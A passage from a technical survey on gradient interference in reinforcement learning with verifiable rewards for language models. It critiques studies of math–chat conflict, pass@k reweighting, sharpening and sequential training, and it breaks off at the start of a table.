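When Cai and colleagues trained on the domains separately, mathematics training usually lowered the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, and chat training raised it. This difference is a plausible cause of interference between the domains. If the network controls entropy partly through weights that all prompts share, training on the two domains pushes those weights in opposite directions.

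Frequent negative cosines are weak evidence of interference by themselves, because two unrelated gradients have a negative measured cosine about half the time. Comparing two batches of mathematics prompts would show how often negative values occur when the domain is the same.

### Single prompts and canceling responses

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, compared individual mathematics problems. They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard problem unlearnable if its success rate was still below 10% after training, even though the model had been rewarded for some correct responses.

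One experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B compared gradients from 100 easy problems, 100 hard but learnable ones and 100 unlearnable ones. Before training, the model generated 1,000 responses to each problem, and the LoRA parameter gradients of the correct responses were averaged into one vector per problem. The easy problems' vectors had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another. The unlearnable problems' vectors had low similarities with those of every group, including their own. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, similarities among easy problems were mostly below 0.6.

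The average score of the correct responses is $\nabla_\theta \log p(x)$, which has the same direction as the gradient of the success rate, so a cosine of 0.7 indicates strong positive interference. The directions match only approximately for Chen and colleagues' vectors, because they average over the tokens of each response.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the gradients of correct and incorrect responses cancel, which would leave little to learn from. On hard problems, the two gradients were highly similar at the start of training. On learnable problems they came to oppose each other during training, as on easy ones, while on unlearnable problems they stayed similar. Chen and colleagues also compared each group's correct responses with incorrect responses from the whole training set, and found no clear difference between learnable and unlearnable problems. Because they treat a negative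 cosine as the sign of interference, they conclude that cancellation does not explain the failure to learn.

That conclusion holds only if each gradient includes the sign of its response's advantage. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution share most of their text, so that their log-probability gradients have a cosine of 0.9. Because their advantages have opposite signs, the two solutions' contributions to the update have a cosine of −0.9. If the measured gradients leave out the sign, high similarity between two such responses indicates that their contributions cancel.

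With enough samples, cancellation within a prompt should disappear. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{correct}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average scores of all correct and all incorrect responses under the policy. Since all scores together average to zero,

$$p\,\bar{s}_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}} = 0.$$

The average scores for correct and incorrect responses point in exactly opposite directions, so rewarding correct responses and penalizing incorrect ones both move the weights in the same direction. Any cancellation comes from small groups or from dividing each score by the length of the response, as averaging over tokens does.

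Chen and colleagues' stronger evidence on interference from other problems comes from training the model on unlearnable problems alone, with 64 responses per problem. The average reward still did not improve meaningfully. Easier problems can't have caused that failure, because they were not in the training data. The unlearnable problems could still have interfered with one another, but their low cosine similarities, if accurate, make this unlikely to be the main cause.

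### How sampling noise shrinks a cosine

A measured gradient $\hat{g}$ is the true gradient $g$ plus noise from the choice of prompts and responses. If the noise in two gradients is independent, it adds nothing on average to their inner product. But it makes both vectors longer, so the cosine moves toward zero:

$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \sqrt{\rho_i\,\rho_j}\;\cos(g_i, g_j), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\|g_i\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g}_i\|^2}.$$

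If the true gradient accounts for 1% of the squared length of each measured gradient, a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as −0.005. With 99 times as many samples, the true gradient's share would rise to 50% and the measured cosine would be −0.25. A measured cosine near zero is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the noise.

Of the four studies, only Wu and colleagues correct for it, and they correct lengths, not angles. They split each batch in half and take the inner product of the two halves' gradients. The noise in the halves is independent, so on average this product equals the squared length of the true gradient. The same method would correct a cosine:

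$$\cos(g_i, g_j) \approx \frac{\langle \hat{g}_i, \hat{g}_j\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \hat{g}_i', \hat{g}_i''\rangle\,\langle \hat{g}_j', \hat{g}_j''\rangle}},$$

where the primes mark the two halves. If the product of two halves is itself close to zero or negative, the batch is too small to measure an angle.

The scores that Zhu and colleagues compared are especially vulnerable to noise because a single response contains very little of the expected gradient. The total weight changes in their study should contain less noise. If the expected gradient kept a steady direction and made up 1% of each step's squared length, it would make up about 50% of the total change's squared length after 100 steps. That much noise would shrink a cosine of −0.5 to about −0.25, not to 0.00001. In a real run, though, the gradient's direction changes as the model learns.

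LoRA can also make similar training look unrelated. It starts one of its two thin matrices at random, and early in training the weights change only along the directions in that matrix. For a weight matrix with 1,536 inputs, two rank-64 runs that receive identical gradients but start from different random matrices would have weight changes with a cosine of about 64/1,536, or 0.04. Zhu and colleagues could check for both effects by training on mathematics twice with different random seeds. A cosine near 0.00001 between those two runs would mean the near-zero values between tasks are not evidence of separation.

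Noise could also produce part of the pattern that Chen and colleagues found. In 1,000 attempts, a model gives about 500 correct responses to an easy problem it solves half the time, but only 10 to a hard problem it solves 1% of the time. Suppose the true cosine between every pair of problems is 0.7, and 1% of each response's squared gradient length is signal. The measured cosine would be 0.58 between two easy problems, 0.19 between an easy and a hard one, and 0.06 between two hard ones. The hard problems would look like outliers even though they were not. Learnable problems also started with success rates below 10%, so comparing them with unlearnable ones is fairer, but success rates can still differ within that range. Averaging the same number of correct responses for every problem would remove the effect of unequal counts.

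Supervised training uses fixed responses, which avoids the noise from sampling them. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compared gradients for different wordings of one task in supervised training and found a mean cosine of about 0.54, far above the near-zero values in reinforcement learning. Yet the gradients had opposite signs on 57–64% of parameters. These results are compatible because large entries dominate a cosine, while a count of signs weights every parameter equally. For two gradients with normally distributed entries, a cosine of 0.54 would correspond to opposite signs on about 32% of parameters, and the share would be higher if counted across more than two wordings. Gradients can therefore disagree in sign on many parameters even when an update for one wording helps the others.

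### Why the measurements differ

| Study | Comparison | Weights | Result | Treatment of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Total changes after separate runs on four tasks | LoRA | Cosine about 0.00001 | No baseline |
| Zhu and colleagues | Scores on different tasks | LoRA | Cosine about 0.001 | No baseline |
| Wu and colleagues | Task gradients in joint training | Last attention block | Squared lengths differ by up to 15 and 33 times | Corrected lengths |
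| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics and chat in joint training | All weights | Frequent negative cosines | No baseline |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct responses to single problems | LoRA | Cosines above 0.7 between easy problems | Average over many responses |

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Zhu and colleagues used tasks that all require a long chain of reasoning ending in an answer a program can check. A reward model for chat may give high scores to quite different responses, and the opposite changes in entropy suggest that it does. However, the logic games also have answers a program can check, and they still interfered with mathematics and code.

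Measured conflict also depends on the stage of training. At the best compromise between two equally weighted tasks, the gradients cancel, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. Conflict should therefore become more visible as a joint run approaches this compromise, which separate runs never reach. Cai and colleagues measured gradients during joint training, while Zhu and colleagues compared the end results of separate runs.

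Harm depends on how the weight change for one task affects the other task's objective, and even an exact cosine between the two tasks' weight changes does not measure this. In the earlier example with features $f_A = (1, 0)$ and $f_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$, suppose prompt B already meets its target before training. Training on B alone would not change the weights, so there would be no weight change to compare with A's, but training on A would still lower B's logit.

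Averaging gradients over prompts can turn a weak conflict between domains into a much stronger one. Suppose all prompts have gradients of equal length, with a cosine of 0.05 between prompts in the same domain and −0.02 between prompts in different domains. Averaging the gradients of 32 prompts from each domain cancels much of the prompt-specific components, and the cosine between the two averages is about −0.25. In the same model, gradients would therefore be nearly perpendicular when compared between single prompts but clearly in conflict when compared between domains.

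The choice of weights seems less likely to explain the largest gap, since the cosines above 0.7 from Chen and colleagues and the 0.00001 from Zhu and colleagues were both measured on LoRA parameters. Chen and colleagues also found that similarities on LoRA parameters correlated highly with similarities on all parameters of the 0.5-billion-parameter model. But combining modules can hide conflict. If two gradients have a cosine of −0.5 in one module and 0.5 in another, and their lengths are the same in both, their cosine across the two modules is zero.

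## Trade-offs between easy and hard problems

Gradients can also conflict within a single subject, between problems the model usually solves and problems it rarely solves. Which group loses depends on how heavily each is weighted during training. Barakat and colleagues found that average accuracy fell when training favored hard problems. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that easy problems crowd out hard ones in ordinary RLVR.

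### How pass@k training reweights prompts

Some developers train a model for pass@k directly, because a system that can check its own answers can afford several attempts. On a prompt with success rate $p(x)$, pass@k is $1-(1-p(x))^k$, so its gradient is

$$w_k(x)\,\nabla p(x), \qquad w_k(x) = k\,(1-p(x))^{k-1}.$$

The weight is never negative, so the pass@k and pass@1 gradients point in the same direction on any single prompt. But the weight varies enormously with the prompt's success rate. For $k=8$ it is 3.8 at a success rate of 10%, 0.06 at 50% and 0.0000008 at 90%. If their gradients are equally long, one prompt at 10% contributes as much to the update as nearly five million prompts at 90%. This is reasonable if only pass@8 matters, since a model that succeeds 90% of the time almost never fails eight times in a row.

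Let $J_1$ and $J_k$ be pass@1 and pass@k averaged over all prompts. Barakat and colleagues define the agreement score of a prompt as $a(x) = \langle \nabla p(x), \nabla J_1\rangle$. It is positive if a small step for that prompt raises average pass@1, and negative if the step lowers it. Then

$$\langle \nabla J_k, \nabla J_1\rangle = \mathbb{E}[w_k a] = \mathbb{E}[w_k]\,\mathbb{E}[a] + \mathrm{cov}(w_k, a) = \mathbb{E}[w_k]\,\|\nabla J_1\|^2 + \mathrm{cov}(w_k, a).$$

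The second equality is the definition of covariance, and the third holds because the scores average to $\|\nabla J_1\|^2$. The two averaged gradients therefore oppose each other exactly when

$$\mathrm{cov}(w_k, a) < -\,\mathbb{E}[w_k]\,\|\nabla J_1\|^2.$$

This happens only if some prompts have negative scores and those prompts mostly have high weights. The condition is easier to meet when $\nabla J_1$ is short because, with the per-prompt gradients otherwise unchanged, the covariance shrinks in proportion to the length of $\nabla J_1$, while the right-hand side shrinks with its square. A model with little left to gain in average pass@1 is therefore more prone to this conflict.

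Barakat and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two prompts and two possible answers. The prompts have nearly the same features, $(1, -0.1)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, but opposite correct answers. The model solves the first 86% of the time and the second 10% of the time. One large gradient step to improve pass@10 lowers the first to about 72% and raises the second to about 21%. Average pass@1 falls from 48% to 46%. Average pass@10 rises from 83% to 95%, because the second prompt improves and ten attempts at the first still almost always include a correct answer.

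This conflict doesn't force a compromise at the optimum either, since the features are not identical and large enough weights can solve both prompts.

### Agreement scores on mathematics and code

Barakat and colleagues computed agreement scores for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They sampled 32 responses to each of 2,000 competition problems and computed gradients only for the final hidden layer. They then removed problems of medium difficulty. For the Llama model, this left 464 problems with success rates above 85% and 86 with rates below 10%. For the Qwen model, it left 627 above 85% and 29 below 5%.

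Easy problems mostly had positive scores and hard problems mostly negative ones. For the Llama model, the average score was +0.0028 and the average of score times pass@k weight was −0.0011. For the Qwen model, the two averages were +0.030 and −0.274. The covariance condition therefore held for both models on these problems, and for the Llama model at every combination of difficulty thresholds tested.

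The unweighted averages can't be negative because they equal a squared length, so their positive sign is not a finding. The difference between easy and hard problems also depends on which problems were selected. Easy problems made up 84% of the Llama set and 96% of the Qwen set, so they dominated the average gradient that defines agreement. If two groups of problems have exactly opposite gradients of equal length, the smaller group always gets the negative scores. With 464 hard problems and 86 easy ones, the easy ones would have appeared harmful. Including problems of medium difficulty, which tend to have the longest gradients, might have changed the average in either direction.

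The hard problems' gradients are also noisy. Barakat and colleagues report weights of about 12, 4 and 1 for the hard problems on the Llama model, which fit $k=32$ and one, two or three correct responses out of 32. If so, the gradients of the 38 hard problems with the largest weights each came from a single correct response. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows how much the number of correct responses can affect measured gradient similarity. It re-examined hard problems of the kind that Chen and colleagues called unlearnable. Gradients were at first 2.3 times as similar to one another among easy problems as among these hard ones, but only 1.5 times as similar once both groups had the same number of correct responses.

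Noise alone would not make the hard problems' scores consistently negative, but bias might affect the easy problems' scores. Responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with the least likely tokens excluded, so if all the responses to a problem are correct, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over them points toward a policy closer to the sharpened distribution they were sampled from. This direction could be similar for all easy problems, which would make them agree with one another even though their success rates can't rise much further.

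The results on code have a related weakness. Among 164 HumanEval problems, 5.6% of pairs had negative inner products on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among 60 problems from MBPP, another code benchmark, 23.3% of pairs did on Llama-3.1-8B. The most negative pair on HumanEval had a cosine of −0.198, but every sampled response to both problems was correct. A problem with a 100% success rate has no gradient, so this apparent conflict must come from the sampling. Four of the five most negative pairs on MBPP were also between problems that the model solved more than 80% of the time, whereas the theory needs conflict between easy and hard problems.

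### A training run for pass@8

In the LoRA experiment mentioned earlier, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five 500-step runs with different random seeds. They evaluated the model on 500 other problems, not filtered by difficulty, with 32 responses per problem, and computed gradients for all trained LoRA parameters.

| Step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between pass@1 and pass@8 gradients |
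|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Both changes between the first and last rows are well outside the 95% confidence intervals. Small losses on many easy problems could produce this pattern. If the success rate on each of four problems falls from 95% to 90% and the rate on a fifth rises from 2% to 5%, average pass@1 drops by 3.4 points, but average pass@8 rises by 3.7.

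This is better evidence than the agreement scores because the evaluation problems were not in the training data, so any change in success on them must have come from updates for other problems. However, the experiment lacks a matching run for pass@1. Noisy updates can damage a well-tuned model whatever the objective, so without that run it is unclear how much of the 2.4-point loss comes from the reweighting. Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model, one benchmark and one value of $k$.

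Reweighting also can't help with problems the model never solves. Their weight is at its maximum, $k$, but $\nabla p(x)$ is practically zero, and so is any estimate of it from samples that all fail. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it almost never solved. Training for pass@k made fewer of these problems solvable than training for pass@1 did, and the number fell further as $k$ increased.

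### Lost coverage in ordinary training

Ordinary RLVR weights every prompt's gradient of $p(x)$ equally, apart from GRPO's normalization. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem. They tested the models on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and Minerva and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

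On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average pass@1 rose throughout training, but average pass@256 fell below that of the original model after about 300 steps and kept falling. Since pass@256 on a single problem depends only on its success rate $p(x)$, that rate must have fallen on some problems, particularly those the original model rarely solved.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues built a probe set by sampling four responses from the original model for each training problem. After an update, they measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses to problems outside the training batch:

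$$\Delta^+ = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{t+1}(y^+ \mid x') - \log \pi_t(y^+ \mid x')\big].$$

They divide the log-probability of a response by its length in tokens. A negative value counts as negative interference, and values became more negative during training. They also compare pairs of checkpoints on the test problems, using correct responses sampled from the earlier checkpoint. They report a strong correlation between the drop in the likelihood of these responses and the drop in pass@128. But both quantities drift over a run, so checkpoints further apart will tend to differ more in both, even if neither causes the other.

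### What a fall in likelihood measures

A correct response can become less likely while the problem becomes easier for the model. For correct responses sampled from the old policy, the average change in log-probability splits into a change in success and distortion, as the distance from a target did. With $\pi^+$ for the policy restricted to correct responses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^+_{\text{old}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\Big] = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^+_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi^+_{\text{new}}\big).$$

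The distortion term can only lower the total. Suppose a model writes each of two correct proofs 20% of the time, and after training it writes the first 79% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Success has doubled from 40% to 80%, which adds 0.69 nats, but the distortion subtracts 1.50. The average change is −0.81 nats, although pass@k has risen for every $k$. A model trained on this one problem alone could change in exactly this way, with no effect between prompts. (Dividing by length makes the numbers smaller and gives shorter responses more influence, but doesn't remove the ambiguity.)

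Falling likelihoods therefore do not show that the model has stopped solving problems without a separate estimate of $p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}$. The probe set is poorly suited to estimating this ratio on hard problems, because a problem solved 5% of the time has only a 19% chance of yielding at least one correct response out of four. The average may mostly describe problems the model solved often and still solves.

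The training schedule does support a weaker conclusion. A run of 500 steps with 64 problems each covers 32,000 problems, fewer than the 40,000 available. If the run drew problems without repetition, it trained on each one at most once, and never on the test problems. Direct training on a problem can then explain very little of the change in its old solutions. Most of the change must have come from training on other problems, through the shared weights, even if the only change was in which correct solution the model prefers.

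The clearest example is a change in how the Qwen models solve problems. Before training, they sometimes wrote Python code and sometimes used ordinary language. Code was more accurate on Minerva, while language was more accurate on the training problems and the other three benchmarks. During training, the models almost entirely stopped using code, including on Minerva. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on Minerva fell from 70.7% to 65.1%, although pass@1 rose from 16.8% to 24.0%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@256 to the switch. This resembles the case of two prompts with opposite rewards and one shared logit, where the logit moves in the direction rewarded on the more frequent prompt.

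### Training only on problems the model gets wrong

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's greedy response, produced by always choosing the most likely token, is wrong. It also adds a small penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the original model as the first argument. The following figures are averages of their results over the four benchmarks. The last column uses hundreds of attempts per problem on MATH-500 and Minerva.

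| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@k at large $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Original | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| | GRPO | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| | SELF | 29.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Original | 23.8% | 78.1% |
| | GRPO | 38.0% | 74.2% |
| | SELF | 37.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Original | 9.7% | 60.6% |
| | GRPO | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| | SELF | 20.8% | 63.0% |

SELF keeps almost all of the gain in pass@1 and avoids the average loss at large $k$. Nguyen and colleagues say that larger models lose more coverage under GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more than the smaller one on three benchmarks, but it gained on AIME 2024, so its average loss was slightly lower. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three points.

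These results don't establish that easy problems caused the loss, because SELF changes the penalty as well as the data. The penalty increases when the model makes the original model's responses unlikely, so it protects solutions that the model rarely samples. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that such penalties improve both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and reduce the loss in pass@k relative to the original model. SELF also raises $\Delta^+$, but the penalty nearly guarantees this by directly rewarding high likelihood on the original model's responses. Running GRPO with only the data filter and again with only the penalty would show what each contributes.

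### Sharpening on each prompt

Researchers who don't invoke interference usually describe the loss of coverage as sharpening, the concentration of probability on solutions the model already finds easily. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, explain why training for pass@k reduces it without any reference to effects between prompts. They replace the reward in the penalized objective with pass@k and solve for the best policy on each prompt separately. The answer is again a tilted target, but with a different penalty for each prompt:

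$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta_{\text{eff}}(x)}, \qquad \beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}}.$$

The target's success rate $p^*$ appears on both sides. With $p_0$ as the reference policy's success rate, it is the unique solution of

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta \log \frac{p^*(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p^*)}.$$

The denominator of $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is the weight from the pass@k gradient, evaluated at the target. The penalty becomes very large on easy prompts, which holds the policy near the reference, and becomes smaller on hard prompts. The targets at $\beta = 0.5$ are as follows.

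| Reference success rate | Target for pass@1 | Target for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 35.1% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.0% |

This creates a trade-off even without interference. A model that met every pass@8 target would have a lower average pass@1 than one that met every pass@1 target, about 49% instead of 57% if the three kinds of prompt were equally common.

Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on competition mathematics with these prompt-specific penalties or equivalent changes to the reward. On AIME 2026, training with $k>1$ usually improved pass@1 less than ordinary training but did better when the model had many attempts. One of their methods, which needs only one new response per prompt at each update, matched a method that samples at least $k$. These results support using the formula for training, but they don't show that sharpening occurs separately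 on each prompt, because increasing the penalty on easy prompts also reduces their influence on the shared weights.

The per-prompt optimum can't explain the fall in pass@1 that Barakat and colleagues found or the fall in pass@256 that Nguyen and colleagues found. The left-hand side of the equation for $p^*$ is positive, so $p^*$ is always above $p_0$. Each prompt's success rate would therefore rise under either objective, and average pass@1 or pass@k could fall below its starting value only if something else lowered success on some prompts.

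*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual RLVR objective doesn't depend on how the policy divides its probability among correct responses, so training can drop all but one of them without lowering the reward. That reduces variety but doesn't change the total probability of a correct response, $p(x)$, so a preference for some correct solutions over others isn't enough to lower pass@k on that problem either.

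Finite samples might explain more. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct solutions can disappear before training samples them often enough to reinforce them. But with a reward of 0 or 1, a group of wrong responses produces no update, so updates for other prompts must cause the disappearance unless the objective has another term. With the rewards that Nguyen and colleagues used, a prompt's own updates could also make its correct solutions disappear. They gave +1 to a correct answer, −0.5 to a wrong answer in the required format and −1 to anything else. If a group has six well-formatted wrong answers and two badly formatted ones, each of the six gets an advantage of about +0.54, so training reinforces wrong answers even though the group has no correct one.

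### Sharpening that spreads between prompts

Sharpening can also spread from one prompt to another, which is a kind of interference. Suppose each problem has one correct and one wrong answer, and training can only multiply every problem's log-odds by the same factor, as lowering the sampling temperature does. If the model starts with success rates of 60% on one problem and 2% on another, doubling the log-odds raises the first to 69% and lowers the second to 0.04%.

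Average pass@1 rises from 31% to 35%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 55%. Sharpening helps on the problem where the model already favors the correct answer and hurts on the one where it favors a wrong answer, so the two problems' gradients with respect to the shared factor have opposite signs. Ordinary training follows the first problem because its gradient is larger.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer different answers than the original model, even on questions they had not yet solved. It interprets this as a loss of variety that spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that the original model assigned low likelihood to correct solutions of the problems on which success fell, and high likelihood to those of the problems that improved. Both results are consistent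 with a shared sharpening factor, but also with competition between particular solution methods.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training makes some previously unsolved problems solvable within 256 attempts, but that average pass@256 can still fall because other problems are no longer solved. For problems the model rarely solves, some of these changes may be due to chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.3% is solved within 256 attempts about 54% of the time, so between two evaluations it would have about a 25% chance of appearing newly solved and the same chance of appearing lost.

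### An experiment that would separate the accounts

To test whether sharpening on each prompt is enough, one could train one copy of a model on hard problems alone and another on the same hard problems plus easy ones. Both runs would need the same number of responses and updates for each hard problem. Success on the hard problems should be the same in both runs if each prompt sharpens independently, but lower in the second if easy problems interfere. A third run on easy problems alone would show whether training on them lowers success on hard problems below that of the original model.

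The hard problems should include some that the original model solves perhaps 1% of the time, and each would need thousands of samples to distinguish a change in $p(x)$ from a change in which correct solutions the model produces. Sampling the trained models at a higher temperature would help identify the kind of interference. If they could then solve most of the problems they had stopped solving, the cause would probably be shared sharpening, because a higher temperature is less likely to recover a method that the model has lost.

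Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems that it had almost never solved in 128 attempts before training. They compared this with training on the same problems mixed with 256 others that the original model solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first but leveled off with fewer of them solvable than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems with a success rate of about 60% left even fewer of the hard problems solvable.

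Qu and colleagues repeated the test with one hard and one easy problem. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model improved quickly on it but stagnated on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still needed many more steps to solve the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone. Because the delay depended on the choice of easy problem, the prompts were not sharpening independently. Qu and colleagues attribute the delay to ray interference. Their results are good evidence that easy problems can hold back learning on hard ones, but they can't explain why a trained model would do worse on hard problems than the original model, because the original model almost never solved the hard problems in this test.

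### Whether both findings can hold

Favoring hard prompts can reduce average accuracy even if easy prompts crowd out hard ones in ordinary training. The weights decide which prompt loses. In the earlier example with gradients of unequal length, let the longer one, $(3, 0)$, belong to an easy prompt and the shorter one, $(-0.6, 0.8)$, to a hard prompt. For a small step, the changes in success are proportional to these numbers:

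| Step | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +7.2 | −0.8 | +6.4 |
| Hard prompt only | −1.8 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

When the prompts have equal weight, average performance rises but performance on the hard prompt falls, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. Training for pass@k puts nearly all the weight on the hard prompt, so performance on that prompt improves while the average falls, as Barakat and colleagues found.

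In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) produced both effects in one controlled setting. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Further training on mostly common digits, or on all digits equally, reduced pass@k. Training on mostly rare digits raised pass@k at first, but it fell as the classifier forgot the common digits. They report a similar pattern in language models, where hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it forget easy ones. A classifier that started GRPO from random weights had no drop in pass@k, so the drop depended on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

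SELF seems to be an exception, since it favors hard problems but loses at most one point of average pass@1 relative to GRPO. However, it favors them much less strongly than pass@8 does. If the greedy response is wrong on two problems, one solved 40% of the time and the other 5%, SELF weights them equally, while pass@8 gives the harder one 25 times the weight of the easier one. SELF's penalty also helps preserve old solutions.

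The starting models also differ. The Qwen model that Nguyen and colleagues trained began with an average pass@1 of about 22% and could still learn things that help on almost every problem, such as finishing with an answer in the required format. The model that Barakat and colleagues trained already solved 70% of its test problems and probably had fewer such improvements left to offset the harm to easy problems.

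## Training together, in sequence and separately

A developer who wants one model for several tasks can train on all of them together, train on them one after another, or train separate models and merge their weight changes. In joint training, when performance on one task starts to fall, that task's gradients counteract the decline. In sequential training, an earlier task contributes no gradients once its stage is over, so later updates can degrade it without correction. When models are trained separately and merged, neither run includes gradients from the other's task, so neither can adjust for interference between their weight changes.

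### Mathematics and chat

Cai and colleagues found frequent gradient conflict when they trained jointly on mathematics and chat. They also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each domain alone and on both in sequence. Their mathematics score is the average of MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K (school-level word problems). Their chat score is the average of three benchmarks on which another language model judges the responses. An epoch is one pass through a domain's training prompts.

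| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, 2 epochs | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Mathematics only, 4 epochs | 60.3 | 8.1 |
| Chat only, 2 epochs | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat only, 4 epochs | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| Joint, 2 epochs of each | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics (2), then chat (2) | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat (2), then mathematics (2) | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Chat (4), then mathematics (2) | 61.6 | 47.2 |
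| Chat (4), then mathematics (4) | 60.0 | 40.3 |

The joint run made as many passes over each domain's data as the 2-epoch specialists did, but scored 2.4 points lower than the specialists on mathematics and 9.9 points lower on chat. Raising the share of mathematics steadily improved the mathematics score, but even a mixture with 90% mathematics scored below the mathematics specialist.

The loss looks less general when the benchmarks are considered individually. More than half of the mathematics gap comes from AIME, where the specialist scored 15.0% and the joint model 10.8%, a difference of five answers out of 120. Doubling the length of mathematics-only training also lowered the score by a point, so gaps of that size mean little. On chat, nearly all the loss comes from AlpacaEval, where the model's win rate against stored GPT-4 responses fell from 57.2% to 26.2%. On WildBench, which also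 tests open-ended conversation, the joint model did slightly better than the chat specialist.

Cai and colleagues later added a third domain, instruction following, to the mixture. The joint model then scored 59.3 on mathematics and 49.3 on chat, and its chat score was higher than the 2-epoch chat specialist's. Training on instruction following may improve chat directly, but the result makes it unlikely that mathematics and chat place incompatible demands on a model of this size.

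In sequential training, the order mattered. Two epochs of mathematics after chat lowered the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0, while two epochs of chat after mathematics lowered the mathematics score only from 61.3 to 60.0. An earlier stage could also limit what the model learned later. Chat training reached 38.3 when it followed mathematics, compared with 47.9 when it came first. The corresponding difference for mathematics was smaller, at 60.4 compared with 61.3.

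Cai and colleagues attribute these asymmetries to entropy. They argue that mathematics training narrows the policy, so chat training that follows it starts with less variety to explore. Entropy on the chat prompts did stay below that of the chat-only run. They recommend training first on the domain that keeps entropy high. However, they didn't vary entropy while keeping the order fixed. Also, mathematics after chat was no better than mathematics alone, although one might expect it to be better if the extra entropy helped exploration.

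Their own results on Llama-3.1-8B go against the recommendation. Training in the recommended order, chat and then mathematics, left the model with a chat score of −0.1 (one of the benchmarks allows negative scores). The reverse order gave a chat score of 31.0, slightly above a chat specialist's 29.2, so training on mathematics first had not limited what the model could learn about chat. The recommended order gave a better mathematics score, 36.0 against 32.1, but a lower overall average.

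The length of the second stage also mattered. A Qwen model trained for four epochs on chat and then two on mathematics performed about as well as both 2-epoch specialists. Two more epochs of mathematics lowered its chat score by 6.9 points without improving its mathematics score.

Some of the forgetting may affect how the model formats its responses more than its ability to solve problems. When Cai and colleagues rewarded only correct answers during the mathematics stage, the mathematics score dropped sharply once chat training began. When they also required the model to mark its reasoning and answer in a fixed layout, the score started lower but continued to rise during chat training.

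The largest loss in their experiments looks similar. When the Qwen model was trained on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following, its mathematics score fell from 60.0 to 0.9 during the last stage. Over the same stage, its average on benchmarks of general knowledge and logic rose from 30.8 to 35.3. A model that had lost its ability to reason would be unlikely to improve on those benchmarks, so it may have stopped presenting its mathematics answers in a form the checker could parse.

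### Four tasks that a program can check

Zhu and colleagues made the same comparisons for mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles, starting from models that had already learned to reason at length. The table shows the average improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, across six benchmarks. "Summed" means they added the weight changes from the four separate runs. PPO is an older algorithm than GRPO and usually estimates advantages with a second network.

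| Model and method | Separate | Joint | Sequential | Summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
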